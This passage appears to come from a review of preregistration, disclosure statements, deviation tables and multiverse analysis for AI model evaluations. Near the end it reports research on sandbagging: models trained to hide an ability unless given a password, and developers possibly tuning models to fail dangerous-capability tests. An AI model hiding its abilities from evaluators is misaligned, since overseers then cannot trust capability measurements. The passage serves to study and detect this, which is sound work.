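| 5 | Nothing, and they can prove that they have had no access | "providing proof that the authors have not yet accessed the data" |
| 4 | Nothing, but readers have only their word for it | "self-certifying that no such access has occurred" |
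| 3 | They have the data but say they haven't looked | "have not yet observed the data" |
| 2 | They have seen part of the data, but not all the key variables | "have not observed key variables within the data" |
| 1 | They have seen the key variables but not run the planned analyses | "have not yet performed the proposed analyses on the key variables in the data" |
| 0 | They know the results, so the study is ineligible | "already know the outcomes of the prospective (planned) analyses" |

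At Levels 1 and 2, authors usually have to add safeguards. They can adopt a stricter statistical threshold, recruit an analyst who doesn't know which results are which, or run a multiverse analysis, which means carrying out and reporting every defensible version of the analysis. If a study combines datasets at different levels, the lowest level applies to the whole article. The platform displays the level next to the abstract once it has approved the finished study.

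The boundary between Levels 1 and 0 depends on whether the authors know the answer. A psychologist who has seen every value of two variables can still be at Level 1 if she hasn't calculated how they are related. This is reasonable for a survey, since nobody can work out a correlation by scrolling through thousands of rows. It is less reasonable for most AI evaluations, where the main result is an average. An evaluator who scrolls through a column of marks and sees that nearly all are correct knows roughly what the average will be. The platform partly allows for this, because authors also risk dropping to Level 0 if they discover the "likely conclusions" before their plan is accepted.

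Pilot data don't lower a study's level, but the authors must keep them separate from the registered study, which has to be able to answer the question without them. Authors with a fixed start date can also begin collecting data before the platform has accepted their plan. The study then drops from Level 6 to Level 3 or below, but it still counts as a registered report (Peer Community In, 2020). Starting early is risky because reviewers may find a flaw too late for the authors to fix it, and some journals won't automatically accept work below a certain level. It would still suit AI evaluators, who can seldom wait for reviewers to finish.

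By contrast, another journal, EBT, will accept even a complete Level 0 plan in principle, but it won't call the resulting article a registered report. This seems a sensible compromise, because reviewers can still improve the methods and readers don't get a misleading label. Under its policy, *Our workflow for Registered Reports submissions*, a complete plan can become a registered report as long as the authors haven't performed the planned analyses on any of the data. This includes systematic reviews by authors who know the literature well enough to predict what they will find. The editors say they don't use the severity of the test as a criterion, although Lakens and colleagues have argued for it. Instead, authors declare in a cover letter how much of the data they have seen and analysed.

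### Templates for stating prior knowledge

*Recommendations for Increasing the Transparency of Analysis of Preexisting Data Sets* (Weston, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) gives practical advice to psychologists who want to use existing data. Teaching notes from the ABCD Workshop, which cite the article, warn that exposure to data can be subtle and tell researchers to report earlier analyses, including unpublished ones, and anything they have read about the data.

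Mertens and Krypotos (2019) argue in *Preregistration of analyses of preexisting data* that such analyses should be registered, and they supply a template. They note that people who reanalyse data can't change major features of the original study, such as its sample size. AI evaluators can change almost anything and rerun the test, so they have less excuse than psychologists for relying on data they have already seen.

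The template by Mertens and Krypotos has ten questions. *Preregistration of secondary data analysis* (van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) presents one with 25, which grew out of a 2018 conference session. Three of its questions cover what the researchers using it already know.

- **Question 8.** Each author gives the dates on which they downloaded the data and first looked at them.
- **Question 17.** Each author lists their earlier papers, drafts and talks based on the dataset, with the relevant variables they analysed. They also mention relevant work by close colleagues, who may have passed on what they learned.
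- **Question 18.** Each author states anything they know about the data that may be relevant to the planned analysis, whether from their own work, published research or the documentation.

In the worked example, two authors want to use the Wisconsin survey to test whether religious people do more for others. They have used the same survey to study personality, and found that agreeable people scored higher on a different set of questions about helpfulness and trust. Research on other data links agreeableness to religiosity, so the authors have a hint of what they will find. They disclose this and control for agreeableness in the analysis. They also mention a graduate student's unpublished work on depression, which used the same survey, although it is probably irrelevant.

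Van den Akker and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect knowledge. They advise researchers who already know the association they plan to test to give up on a confirmatory analysis or use a different dataset. Researchers who know only something related to the association, as in the example, can go ahead if they report what they know. For an AI evaluator, the new model's score on the test would be direct knowledge, and its predecessor's score on the same test would be indirect. But the predecessor's score may predict the new one very closely, so the evaluator should report that score, because readers learn little from a statement that she has "only indirect knowledge".

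None of the 25 questions is mandatory, although van den Akker and colleagues recommend answering as many as possible. An author could fill in most of the form but skip the three questions that matter most for late registration, so readers should check those answers first.

### Restricted access and blinded analysis

These templates rely on authors to remember and report what they have seen. Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*, also describe ways to control what researchers see in the first place. They discuss four problems with registering an analysis of existing data:

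- The researchers may already know the data.
- They may have no hypothesis to test.
- The planned analysis may turn out not to suit the data.
- The plan may seem to leave too little room for new ideas.

To document prior knowledge, Baldwin and colleagues suggest that the people who manage a dataset keep an electronic checkout record, like a library's, showing who took which data and when. Authors could link to it in their registration. Many datasets have no such record, so they think self-certification is the most feasible option for now. Some AI evaluators can go beyond self-certification by pointing to the model provider's request log.

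Researchers often need to look at the data before they can write a workable plan, for example to find out how many values are missing. Blinded analysis lets them do this without seeing the results. In one version, called data scrambling, an independent data manager randomly shuffles the values so that any relationships between the variables disappear. The researcher tries out her analysis on the scrambled data and registers it before receiving the real data. Shuffling doesn't change the range of values or the number of missing ones, so she can check both, but not anything that depends on how the variables are related.

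An AI evaluator could use scrambling when comparing two models. For each item, a colleague would toss a coin to decide which model's answer to label A and which B. The evaluator could then test her grading script on the answers and count the unreadable ones without learning which model did better overall, unless she recognised a model by its style. Scrambling wouldn't help if she were testing only one model, because shuffling its marks doesn't change their average, and the average is usually the result.

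She would do better to have the outcome withheld, another method Baldwin and colleagues describe. Epidemiologists use it when they compare people who were exposed to something with similar people who were not. They match the two groups, register the plan, and only then look at what happened to each group. The outcome in an AI evaluation is the mark, so a colleague could give the evaluator the transcripts without the answer key. She would decide how to extract the answers and which runs to exclude before anyone marked the answers. This would work well for difficult chemistry questions and badly for simple arithmetic, where she could immediately see whether the model was right. Baldwin and colleagues raise a similar problem with their version, since a variable closely related to the outcome can reveal the result.

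When nobody can restrict access, researchers can register a decision tree, a set of if-then rules for problems they expect. An evaluator might write that if more than 2% of answers are unreadable, she will use a second extraction method and report both results. For unexpected problems, Baldwin and colleagues advise explaining why the method changed and, if possible, also reporting the results from the old method. They also describe testing ideas on one random part of the data and confirming them on the rest, which AI evaluators can do with held-out items.

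Baldwin and colleagues consider multiverse analysis more rigorous than only declaring prior access. Researchers who report every defensible analysis can't pick the one they like. But they still choose which analyses count as defensible, and what they already know can influence that choice, so Baldwin and colleagues suggest registering the list of analyses.

These remedies are all plausible, but Baldwin and colleagues only propose them and call for studies of how well they work. In one study they suggest, randomly chosen researchers would receive a blinded dataset before registering, to test whether they later depart from their plans less often than the others.

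### States of knowledge in an AI evaluation

The table below is this reference's adaptation of the platform's levels to AI evaluations, and PCI Registered Reports has not endorsed it. The table assumes that the plan fixes the whole specification and that the evaluator discloses everything she has seen, including scores published by others.

| What the evaluator has seen | Nearest level | What can still be called confirmatory | What to watch for |
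|---|---|---|---|
| No run yet | 6 | Every analysis in the plan | Someone else's published score for the same model may give the result away |
| Runs stored but unread | 5 if an outside record proves that she had no access, 4 if she only says so, 3 if she has the files | Every analysis in the plan | If there are several stored runs, the plan must name the one that counts |
| Debugging runs read | 6 if she drops those items from the test, 1 if she keeps them | Results on all the other items | She should report every fix she made after reading the output |
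| Some items scored | 6 for the unscored items alone, 1 for the whole test, or 0 if the result is already clear | Results on the unscored items | She can partly predict these results, so the pass threshold needs an independent reason |
| An earlier model scored on all items | 6 for the new model's own score, 2 for a comparison with the earlier model, or 0 if the conclusion is already clear | The new model's score; the comparison only in part, since she already knows half of it | The two models may succeed and fail on mostly the same items |
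| The target model scored | 0 | Nothing that depends on that score | A new metric or grader applied to the same answers is exploratory |

Even in the last row, the evaluator may be able to register something. If she has seen the model's accuracy but nobody has looked at how often it refused to answer, she could register an analysis of refusals. She would have to consider whether she could already infer the result from the accuracy, since a model that got 98% of the items right can't have refused many.

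How much a researcher learns from partial results depends on how many items she has scored. Suppose she scored m items chosen at random, the model got a share p of them right, and n items remain. She can then predict the model's score on the remaining items with a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)). If the model got 70% right on 20 of 1,000 items, she can predict its score on the other 980 to within about 20 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If it got 70% right on 200 items, she can predict the rest to within about 7 points. This is why a few debugging runs do much less damage than a large pilot, at least to decisions that depend on the overall score.

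Suppose an evaluator sees a model get 70% of the first 200 items right, then registers the prediction that it will score above 60% on the other 800. She will probably be right, but the new items could still prove her wrong. If the model's true success rate were only 55% and it had been lucky on the first 200, it would almost certainly score below 60% on the rest. The new items can't show whether 60% was the right threshold. If she wants to claim that a model above 60% is dangerous, she needs a reason that doesn't depend on the early scores, such as how well human experts do on the same test.

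### Can readers rely on what authors say they knew?

The most obvious weakness of late registration is that readers usually can't check the author's account of prior knowledge, as the Center for Open Science's *Answering your preregistration questions* acknowledges. It also says that registration does much less to reduce bias when researchers know the data intimately, but that stating what they know is the best they can do in some situations. On the PCI Registered Reports scale, only Level 5 requires proof that the authors haven't accessed existing data, while at Level 4 and below they certify it themselves.

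Van den Akker and colleagues have two replies. First, readers can compare an author's list of earlier work with what she says she knows, and will be suspicious if she has written three papers on a dataset but claims to know nothing about it. This comparison is less useful in AI evaluation, where most runs never lead to a paper. Second, the template ends with a promise that the author's answers are truthful and that she hasn't registered another plan for the same hypotheses and data. The second part of the promise would make it misconduct to register several versions and reveal only the successful one. Van den Akker and colleagues believe that deliberate deceit is rare and that few researchers would break a formal promise, but give no data to support this.

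Honest authors can also be wrong about what influenced them. Van den Akker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have knowledge they aren't aware of, and advise them to revisit their earlier work and think hard about what might be relevant. This may help an evaluator remember a score she had forgotten, but she still can't know whether she would have chosen the same metric if the score had been different. She should therefore describe what she saw and leave out any assurance that it didn't affect her. She could write, "We tried two prompts on 200 items, and the second scored 6 points higher." A reader can use that to judge how much her choice of prompt might have inflated the result.

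Like Yamada, Baldwin and colleagues worry that registration can give a study more credibility than it deserves. In the worst case they describe, a researcher runs several preliminary analyses and then registers only the one with a striking result. She might truthfully disclose that she has "had access to the data since March" without mentioning the other analyses. A useful disclosure has to list every analysis she tried.

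Defenders try to prevent undue credit by labelling late registrations clearly. PCI Registered Reports publishes the level, EBT doesn't call Level 0 studies "registered reports", and van den Akker and colleagues name the dataset in the title of their example so that readers know the data already existed. But these labels help only people who see and understand them. Someone who reads in a news story that an AI evaluation was "preregistered" won't know whether it was at Level 6 or Level 1. Evaluators can reduce this risk by saying which results they had already seen whenever they mention the registration, as in "registered after we had scored 200 of the 1,000 items".

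Strict advocates could still object that a late plan defeats the purpose of registration, as ICMJE says of clinical trials registered at manuscript submission. Defenders can answer that an evaluator who has already seen some scores can only choose between a late plan and none. Baldwin and colleagues think it debatable how far prior access to data invalidates a registration, but they expect committing to an analysis to reduce questionable practices even then.

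This is a good argument when the evaluator still has important decisions to make and most of the scores are unknown, but a poor one when she has the final score, because the plan can then constrain very little. Accepting late plans might also encourage evaluators to put off registering. Grading the registrations, as PCI Registered Reports does, at least gives them a reason to register before they see any results.

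## The case for full disclosure without registration

The value of a late registration depends on how well the evaluator reports what she had already seen. Some critics of preregistration conclude that this report is what matters. They argue that if she lists every run, publishes the data and shows how the result changes under other reasonable choices, readers can judge the result for themselves and gain little from knowing which analysis she had in mind a month earlier. An evaluator who has already seen scores can still do all of this if she kept her records.

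### Good theories and late analyses

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues made the argument in a 2019 preprint, "Preregistration is redundant, at best", and again in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They reject two claims about how registration makes statistical tests more informative. The strong claim is that it solves statistical problems, such as extra false positives from running many tests. The weak claim is that it prompts researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. In their view, what researchers can learn from a test depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and planning the test early doesn't improve a poor match. They also see little reason to expect that requiring researchers to register would lead to better theories.

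Part of this is true of AI evaluation. An evaluator could register a detailed plan to measure a model's "reasoning" with 1,000 multiplication problems. If the problems don't measure reasoning, readers learn little about reasoning from the score, no matter when she wrote the plan.

*A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, a sentence-by-sentence reply on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, accepts almost all of the paper's main arguments but not its title. It argues that a strong theory would ideally leave researchers little choice about the analysis, but that in practice even astrophysicists need a firewall between the analyst and the data. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends registration more modestly, as harm reduction. In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues argue that it reduces flexibility that researchers don't notice they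 are using. These replies are persuasive for AI evaluation, where there is hardly any theory to determine the right prompt, harness or time limit, which leaves evaluators more choices to make after seeing scores.

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, dispute the more technical claim that researchers can't validly test a hypothesis on data they have already used. They point out that the ordinary t-test uses the same data at least three times: to count the observations, calculate the mean and estimate the spread. The test is valid because statisticians worked out how its result behaves when all three come from one sample. Devezer and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to any earlier look at the data. A researcher who lets the data influence her test has to adjust the test for that influence, an adjustment statisticians call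 conditioning.

An evaluator might see which of two models scored higher and then run a one-sided test in that direction. At the 5% level, such a test normally requires a lead of 1.645 standard errors. But she would have tested the opposite direction if the scores had been reversed, so her real false-positive rate is 10%. Raising the cut-off to 1.96 standard errors returns the rate to 5%, which makes the test valid even though she chose the hypothesis after seeing the data.

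Devezer and colleagues checked this kind of reasoning by simulating a million tests of whether two populations differ, when in fact they don't. They compared three procedures:

- With no plan at all, they let the data choose the direction of the test, then corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the data to see which differences chance would produce. The tests gave false positives at the intended rate.
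- They let the data choose the direction but left out the correction. The false-positive rate was up to twice as high as intended.
- They kept strictly to a registered test that assumed data in the shape of a bell curve, and applied it to data of other shapes. At some significance thresholds these tests also gave too many false positives.

The third procedure is the best evidence that an analysis chosen late can be right, because researchers often can't tell that an assumption has failed until they look at the data. The grading script that read only the first character of each answer is a similar case.

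The correction in the first procedure works only because the researcher knows exactly how the data determined her test. An evaluator who rewrote a prompt after reading forty transcripts can't say what she would have written after reading forty different ones, so nobody can calculate the correction. Devezer and colleagues accept that it usually takes intensive work to turn such results into tools that ordinary researchers can use. They also grant that registries have social benefits, including a record of studies relatively free from publication bias, but they don't think these benefits affect whether the test in any one study is valid.

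### Historical and contemporary transparency

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, reviews 17 arguments for preregistration and distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Historical transparency lets readers compare what researchers did with what they planned, while contemporary transparency lets readers compare it with what else the researchers could have done, planned or not. Researchers provide contemporary transparency by explaining their choices, publishing their data, materials and code, and showing whether the conclusion holds under other sensible analyses. Rubin concludes that readers with this information can judge a finding just as well without knowing the original plan.

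Suppose a researcher registers Test A and then uses Test B. The registration may prompt her to explain the switch. Rubin thinks readers should care more about whether Test B is a good test, and that they can judge this without knowing about Test A.

Rubin takes a similar view of hypotheses. A researcher might find that the men in her sample have higher self-esteem than the women, and only then discover that someone had already proposed this in print. Since the earlier authors didn't use her data, Rubin considers the result a fair test of their idea. This would excuse some late hypotheses in AI evaluation. If another laboratory has already claimed that a certain kind of training weakens a model's arithmetic, an evaluator can test that claim on scores she has already seen. She would still have some freedom to choose which published claim to test.

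Rubin also thinks hidden tests do less harm than people assume. He uses a cartoonist's example in which researchers test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and find one only for green, at p = 0.023. If they claim that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, they must correct for all 20 tests with a threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which the result does not meet. But if they claim a link only for green jelly beans, Rubin would apply the usual threshold of 0.05 and ignore the other 19 tests.

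Rubin is right about the error rate of a single test, but readers don't see a random selection of tests. If no colour has any effect and the researchers publish only significant results, every claim they publish is false, although each test had a 5% chance of a false positive. An AI evaluator who tests a model in 20 languages and reports only a weakness in Dutch misleads readers in the same way. Rubin's remedy of publishing the data would help, because anyone who opened it would find the other 19 languages.

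The researchers could delete the other colours from their files. Rubin replies that this would be fraud, and that people willing to commit fraud could also fake a registration, as Yamada's tricks show. This reply is less convincing for AI evaluation, because evaluators can lose runs without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, an evaluator may overwrite the output of an abandoned prompt because she regards it as debugging rather than data.

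Rubin (2020) concedes in a blog post about the article that registration may provide some useful information when researchers don't share their data or materials. A developer that keeps its test items and transcripts private would fall under this exception, so his argument is not a reason for it to skip registration.

### Disclosure statements and labels

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2012) proposed the best-known disclosure rule in *A 21 Word Solution*, a year after their simulations of false positives. Authors who follow it add one sentence: "We report how we determined our sample size, all data exclusions ..." A manipulation is anything the experimenters varied on purpose. Honest authors can easily add the sentence, while anyone who has hidden a condition must either admit it or lie.

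*The R-Index of Simmons et al.’s 21 Word Solution* (2014) looked for early signs that the sentence works. A search found 326 articles that cited the original paper on false positives, and the analysis covered 11 whose authors claimed to follow its standards. These articles scored an average of 75% on the R-Index, a measure of how likely results are to replicate, and six scored above 90%. Of 18 articles from the journal *Science* that each reported several studies, 13 scored below 50%. This is weak evidence that the sentence changes behaviour, because careful researchers may be more willing to include it. Few researchers had adopted it. None of the ten articles in *Psychological Science* that referred to the original paper did so to declare compliance.

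The sentence also covers only what happened "in the study", and the author decides where the study begins. This gap matters more for AI. An evaluator who tried fifteen prompts last week and one today could truthfully include the sentence if she considers last week's work preparation. She would do better to write, "We report every run of this model on these items by anyone on our team, including runs we made before settling on the final prompt, harness and grader." Longer versions of the original sentence also commit authors to report all analyses and to say whether they set the exclusion rules before analysing the data.

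*Transparency Checklist 1.0*, whose full version has 36 items, treats registration as one of the things to disclose. Researchers who use it state whether they registered the study, link to every registration, and say whether the plan fully described details such as the exclusion rules, the measures and the reason for the sample size.

Labelling analyses as confirmatory or exploratory is another form of disclosure. Hollenbeck and Wright, whom Rubin cites, encourage researchers to form hypotheses after seeing the results as long as they say so openly, which they call THARKing, with a T for "transparently". Rubin thinks the two labels are confused. He argues that if "confirmatory" just means "registered", it is circular to say that registered research is more credible because it is confirmatory. The labels avoid this problem if they describe what the author knew when she chose the analysis,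 because readers can use that information with or without a registration.

### Deviation tables

When a plan exists, authors can list every departure from it in a table. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) offers a standard format, partly because many authors never mention their deviations. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) adds that authors should assess how each change affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. The table below applies advice from both papers to an invented AI evaluation.

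| What the row must contain | Example |
|---|---|
| The part of the plan that changed | Grader |
| The original wording | "The script reads the first character of each answer" |
| What the evaluator did instead | The script extracts the final answer from the whole text |
| Why | 40 of 500 answers began with a word such as "First" |
| When, and what she had seen by then | After scoring all 500 items, before testing the older model |
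| The effect on the result | 61% with the original grader, 68% with the new one |
| Severity and validity | More valid, because the new grader marks correct answers as correct; less severe, because she had seen a disappointing score |

Lakens's two criteria can conflict, as they do in the last row. The evaluator can't remove the doubt about severity, but by reporting both scores she shows how much depends on it.

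An evaluator who never registered a plan can use the same format to report changes from her first working configuration. Readers have to trust her about what that configuration was, whereas they could check it against a registration.

### Reporting every reasonable specification

If a report discloses fifteen prompts but gives results for only one, readers still don't know what the other fourteen would have shown. Multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed for psychology in 2016, addresses this by reporting the results for all of them.

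1. She lists the choices in the study and the defensible options for each.
2. She combines the options in every possible way and removes combinations that make no sense.
3. She runs all the remaining specifications.
4. She reports every result, not just an average or a favourite.

A specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described in 2020, plots these results as a line of points from lowest to highest. Marks under each point show which options produced it, so readers can see whether, say, all the high results come from one prompt.

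Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with its predecessor using three prompts, two harnesses, two graders and two ways of treating runs that time out. These choices give 24 specifications (3 × 2 × 2 × 2). She needs only six runs per model, one for each combination of prompt and harness, because she can apply the graders and timeout rules to the same output. If the new model leads in all 24, her conclusion doesn't depend on these choices. If it leads in the 12 that use one harness and trails in the 12 that use the other, the result depends on the harness, which a single score would not have shown.

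Readers shouldn't treat the 24 results as independent, since they all come from the same items. For a dangerous ability, the highest result may matter more than the middle one, because someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one configuration that works. But the highest of 24 scores is partly luck, so the evaluator should repeat that specification on new items before relying on the score.

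This kind of disclosure is the most useful for an evaluator who has already seen scores because it stops her from picking a favourite specification, although she still decides which options count as defensible.

### Do cheap experiments need registration?

Experiments on AI models can cost almost nothing, and researchers disagree about whether this makes registration pointless or necessary. The dispute began with studies that use language models as stand-ins for human participants. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) ran well-known economics experiments on models to see whether they respond as people do. In one classic survey, about 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. In a later version of their paper, Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 with four price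 rises and six assigned political views, from socialist to libertarian, and collected 100 answers for each combination, 2,400 in all. GPT-4 generally judged larger rises less fair, and its answers were most critical when it was assigned left-leaning views.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) quotes a passage in which Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration suits traditional experiments because their high cost discourages researchers from trying many versions. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Anyone who doubts the result can run a different version. Horton and colleagues did this themselves by translating the shovel question into ten languages, having GPT-4 write ten variations, and asking it for ten more meant to break the pattern. Each check produced another 2,400 answers.

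Horton and colleagues also regard such experiments as closer to economic theory than to observation. Researchers use the simulation to find promising ideas and then test them on people. On this view, there is as little reason to register a simulation as to register a rough calculation. All three disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the documentation for the software they recommend, and Horton discloses that he advises Anthropic.

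The argument is reasonable when a study of people follows. It is harder to apply to AI evaluation, where the model itself is the subject and no later human experiment will expose a mistake. Horton and colleagues say they aren't trying to study models' behaviour for its own sake.

Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the low cost. When trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, researchers can keep searching until one "works", and readers of the finished paper can't see the search. She wants registration to slow this searching, as cost once did. She compares this situation with meta-analysis, in which researchers pool published studies and can redo the analysis endlessly at almost no cost. Many people now endorse registering meta-analyses in advance, which shows that low cost needn't rule out registration, though it isn't evidence that registration works.

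Her catalogue lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust after seeing results, grouped into seven stages.

| Stage | Choices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the model | 5 | Version, randomness settings, how much "thinking room" each condition gets |
| Tools and environment | 5 | Memory between trials, available tools, number of agents, timing of requests |
| Prompt | 5 | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions |
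| Experimental design | 3 | Tasks, test scenarios, number of answers per condition |
| Processing the answers | 4 | How to treat refusals, when to retry a failed request |
| Analysis | 6 | Outcome measure, statistical test, exclusion of outliers |
| Reporting | 3 | Unreported pilots, models left out of the paper |

Vaccaro considers conventional AI benchmarks safer because their test sets and metrics are fixed. She probably overestimates their safety, since Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of harness alone can substantially change a benchmark score.

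### An experiment run 2,430 ways

To show how far these choices can move a result, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. People who first hear a high number usually guess higher. She varied six features of the experiment:

- nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama)
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, a promised incentive, or neither)
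- three distances between the suggested number and a plausible answer
- three ways of introducing the number
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers (keep them or drop them)

These combine to give 2,430 specifications. For each one she calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the suggested number has no effect on the estimate and positive if the estimate moves towards that number. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Her results ranged from below zero, meaning the models' estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.0.

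A researcher could therefore report that language models show human-like anchoring, that they show none, or that they show the opposite effect. She could even report finding the effect in three models from different families, which would look like a robustness check even if she had chosen those three because they agreed.

The full range of results overstates what a careful researcher could get away with reporting. Few reviewers would accept a claim about anchoring that rested on a single question, and averaging over all five questions would remove some of the extreme values. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether models show anchoring. The exercise does show convincingly that a reader who sees the result from one specification can't infer the results from the others.

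### Vaccaro's registration template

Vaccaro's template combines disclosure with registration and, like PREP-Eval, puts the plan first. It asks researchers for the prompts and settings that Thomas and colleagues also request, plus the exact model version and the limits on time and retries. If a second model grades the answers, researchers also fix its version and instructions. For models accessed over the internet, they add the date of access, because a provider may change a model without renaming it.

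The pilot history is the field most relevant to early results. In it, researchers state how many prompt versions they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether what they saw influenced the hypotheses. Vaccaro gives the example of someone who tries fifteen prompts before registering one. This is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment, but the researcher may have picked the prompt because it gave the expected result.

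Readers can estimate how much choosing the best prompt inflated the score only if the paper discloses that its pilot tried fifteen. If a model gets about 70% of 1,000 items right, its score has a standard error of about 1.45 percentage points. If all fifteen prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would on average be 1.74 standard errors too high, or about 2.5 points. Scores on the same items tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure would be smaller. An error of 2.5 points matters little if the new model leads by 20 points, but it could account for all of a two-point lead.

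The template also allows staged plans, in which researchers must write down before a pilot how its results will change the main study. In Vaccaro's example, they would lengthen the context by 500 tokens (units of text) if pilot accuracy fell below 20%, and switch to harder items from a reserve set if it exceeded 90%. An evaluator who has already finished her pilot can't write rules for it, but she could still set them for the remaining stages.

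In robustness studies, researchers list all the models, prompts and settings they will try, and report every result. Vaccaro points out that a study that promises three models and reports all three is much stronger evidence than one that tests six and reports only the three that worked. Researchers can also register a multiverse analysis, along with the rule for summarising its results.

Finally, researchers confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Vaccaro acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee honesty, but thinks it makes dishonesty more damaging to their reputation. An evaluator who has already scored the target model could confirm this only for a new stage with held-out items, and would describe the earlier scores in the pilot history.

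### Whether open code is enough

AI researchers often publish their code, and some consider this a better safeguard than registration because anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that published code makes one analysis path reproducible. A reader who runs it and gets the same 68% knows that the evaluator reported the output correctly, but not whether she tried fourteen other prompts first or whether the result would hold with a different prompt.

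Defenders of open code can answer that readers are free to change the prompt themselves. Running evaluations is as inexpensive for critics as for authors, and a sceptic with the code could run a multiverse analysis in an afternoon. Vaccaro doubts that many will. Reviewers have deadlines, the charges for using a model add up, and nobody in particular is responsible for checking. The original researcher already knows what she tried, so writing it down is far less work for her than reconstructing it would be for readers.

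Sometimes readers can't rerun the experiment because the model is no longer available. Horton and colleagues ran their first experiments on versions of GPT-3 that the provider has since retired. They now supply code that works with almost any model, so readers can check whether the findings hold for newer models, but not whether the original results were typical of GPT-3. Because models can be retired, Vaccaro encourages researchers to archive every input and output. An archive preserves the evidence, provided it includes the abandoned runs.

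Open code is therefore a good safeguard when the model remains available, the test items are public and a run is cheap, but a poor one for a private test of a model that only its developer can use.

### Runs that nobody recorded

Disclosure can cover only what someone recorded or remembers. A researcher may have tried a few questions in a chat window before the project formally began, or a colleague may have run half the test and then left the company. Software that automatically saves every run would record many of these early trials, but only from the day the team installs it. The researcher can honestly write "about fifteen prompts, not all of them logged", which is more useful to readers than a precise number she has guessed.

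Developers can also leave whole evaluations unreported. A disclosure statement comes with a report, so a developer that tests a model on twelve benchmarks and writes up five discloses nothing about the other seven unless the rule explicitly covers them. Early public registration would create a record of all twelve, as with clinical trials. Rubin's contemporary transparency can't replace this, because readers can't examine data from a study they don't know exists.

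Even a complete record wouldn't show what the evaluator would have done if the scores had been different. New data can partly make up for this. Thomas and colleagues observed that a result someone has p-hacked on one model often fails to appear on another, so an evaluator could publish her full history and then test her chosen specification on the next model released. They advise describing the eligible models precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether a new release qualifies, and deciding in advance what to do if the developer starts a new family or retires an old one. Otherwise the evaluator could wait for a model that gives the answer she wants. She would have to write those rules before the model came out, so this remedy depends on registration.

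## The case for revising safety evaluations while they run

An evaluator who commits to a plan before the first run is stuck with any mistakes in it. Suppose she registers a test of whether a model can break into computer systems, but a bug in her harness cuts off the last lines of every task description. The model scores 4%. If she follows the plan strictly, she will report that a possibly dangerous model can do almost nothing. Many people who test models for dangerous abilities therefore want evaluators to keep changing prompts, tools and tasks after they have seen results.

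### Why a fixed protocol can miss an ability

Evaluators who test for danger usually want to know the most a model could do, which they can only find out through elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes common techniques, such as giving the model a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, or having copies of the model criticise each other. According to the post, such techniques can improve performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twenty-fold would. The Institute says a key priority is to avoid underestimating what a model can do.

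METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for this in its guidelines on elicitation. Someone who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can train it further. Users of a widely deployed model will try prompts the evaluator never thought of. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

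*The Elicitation Game* deliberately created the third situation by training models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password. Prompting alone recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only further training revealed it in the models the researchers had made most resistant. An evaluator whose registered plan allowed only prompting would have concluded that those models couldn't write the code.

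Evaluators also have to fix faults they discover during a run. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, reports that it found several faults in its harness software during its first large runs of the benchmark and contributed fixes. CAIS checked its setup by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Small pilots might not have exposed these faults, so even a careful evaluator may have to choose between accepting a faulty result and revising the plan.

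The two possible errors also differ in how much harm they do. A developer that wrongly concludes a model is dangerous delays a release or adds safeguards unnecessarily, but people may get hurt if it wrongly concludes that the model is safe. Suppose a missed danger is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm. Precautions are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 20.

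This is a good reason to act on weak evidence, but it doesn't require scores that err upwards. A developer could measure the ability as accurately as possible and set a lower alarm threshold. Readers would then know how large the safety margin was, whereas they can't easily tell how much caution a long series of undocumented prompt changes has added.

### When choosing the best prompt is cautious

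The best score from several prompts is partly luck, and whether that upward error is cautious depends on what people use the score for.

Suppose a model truly solves 59% of tasks, but choosing the best of several prompts adds 2.5 points by luck, so its reported score is 61.5%. If 60% is the threshold for a dangerous ability, the developer will add safeguards slightly too early. But if the developer uses the same score to advertise that the model "solves more than 60% of tasks", it misleads customers in its own favour.

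METR's guidelines apply the cautious version. Evaluators who have several versions of a model or harness should use whichever performs best, and they shouldn't try to lower the total score through their choices about excluding or rerunning failed attempts. METR would treat a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming.

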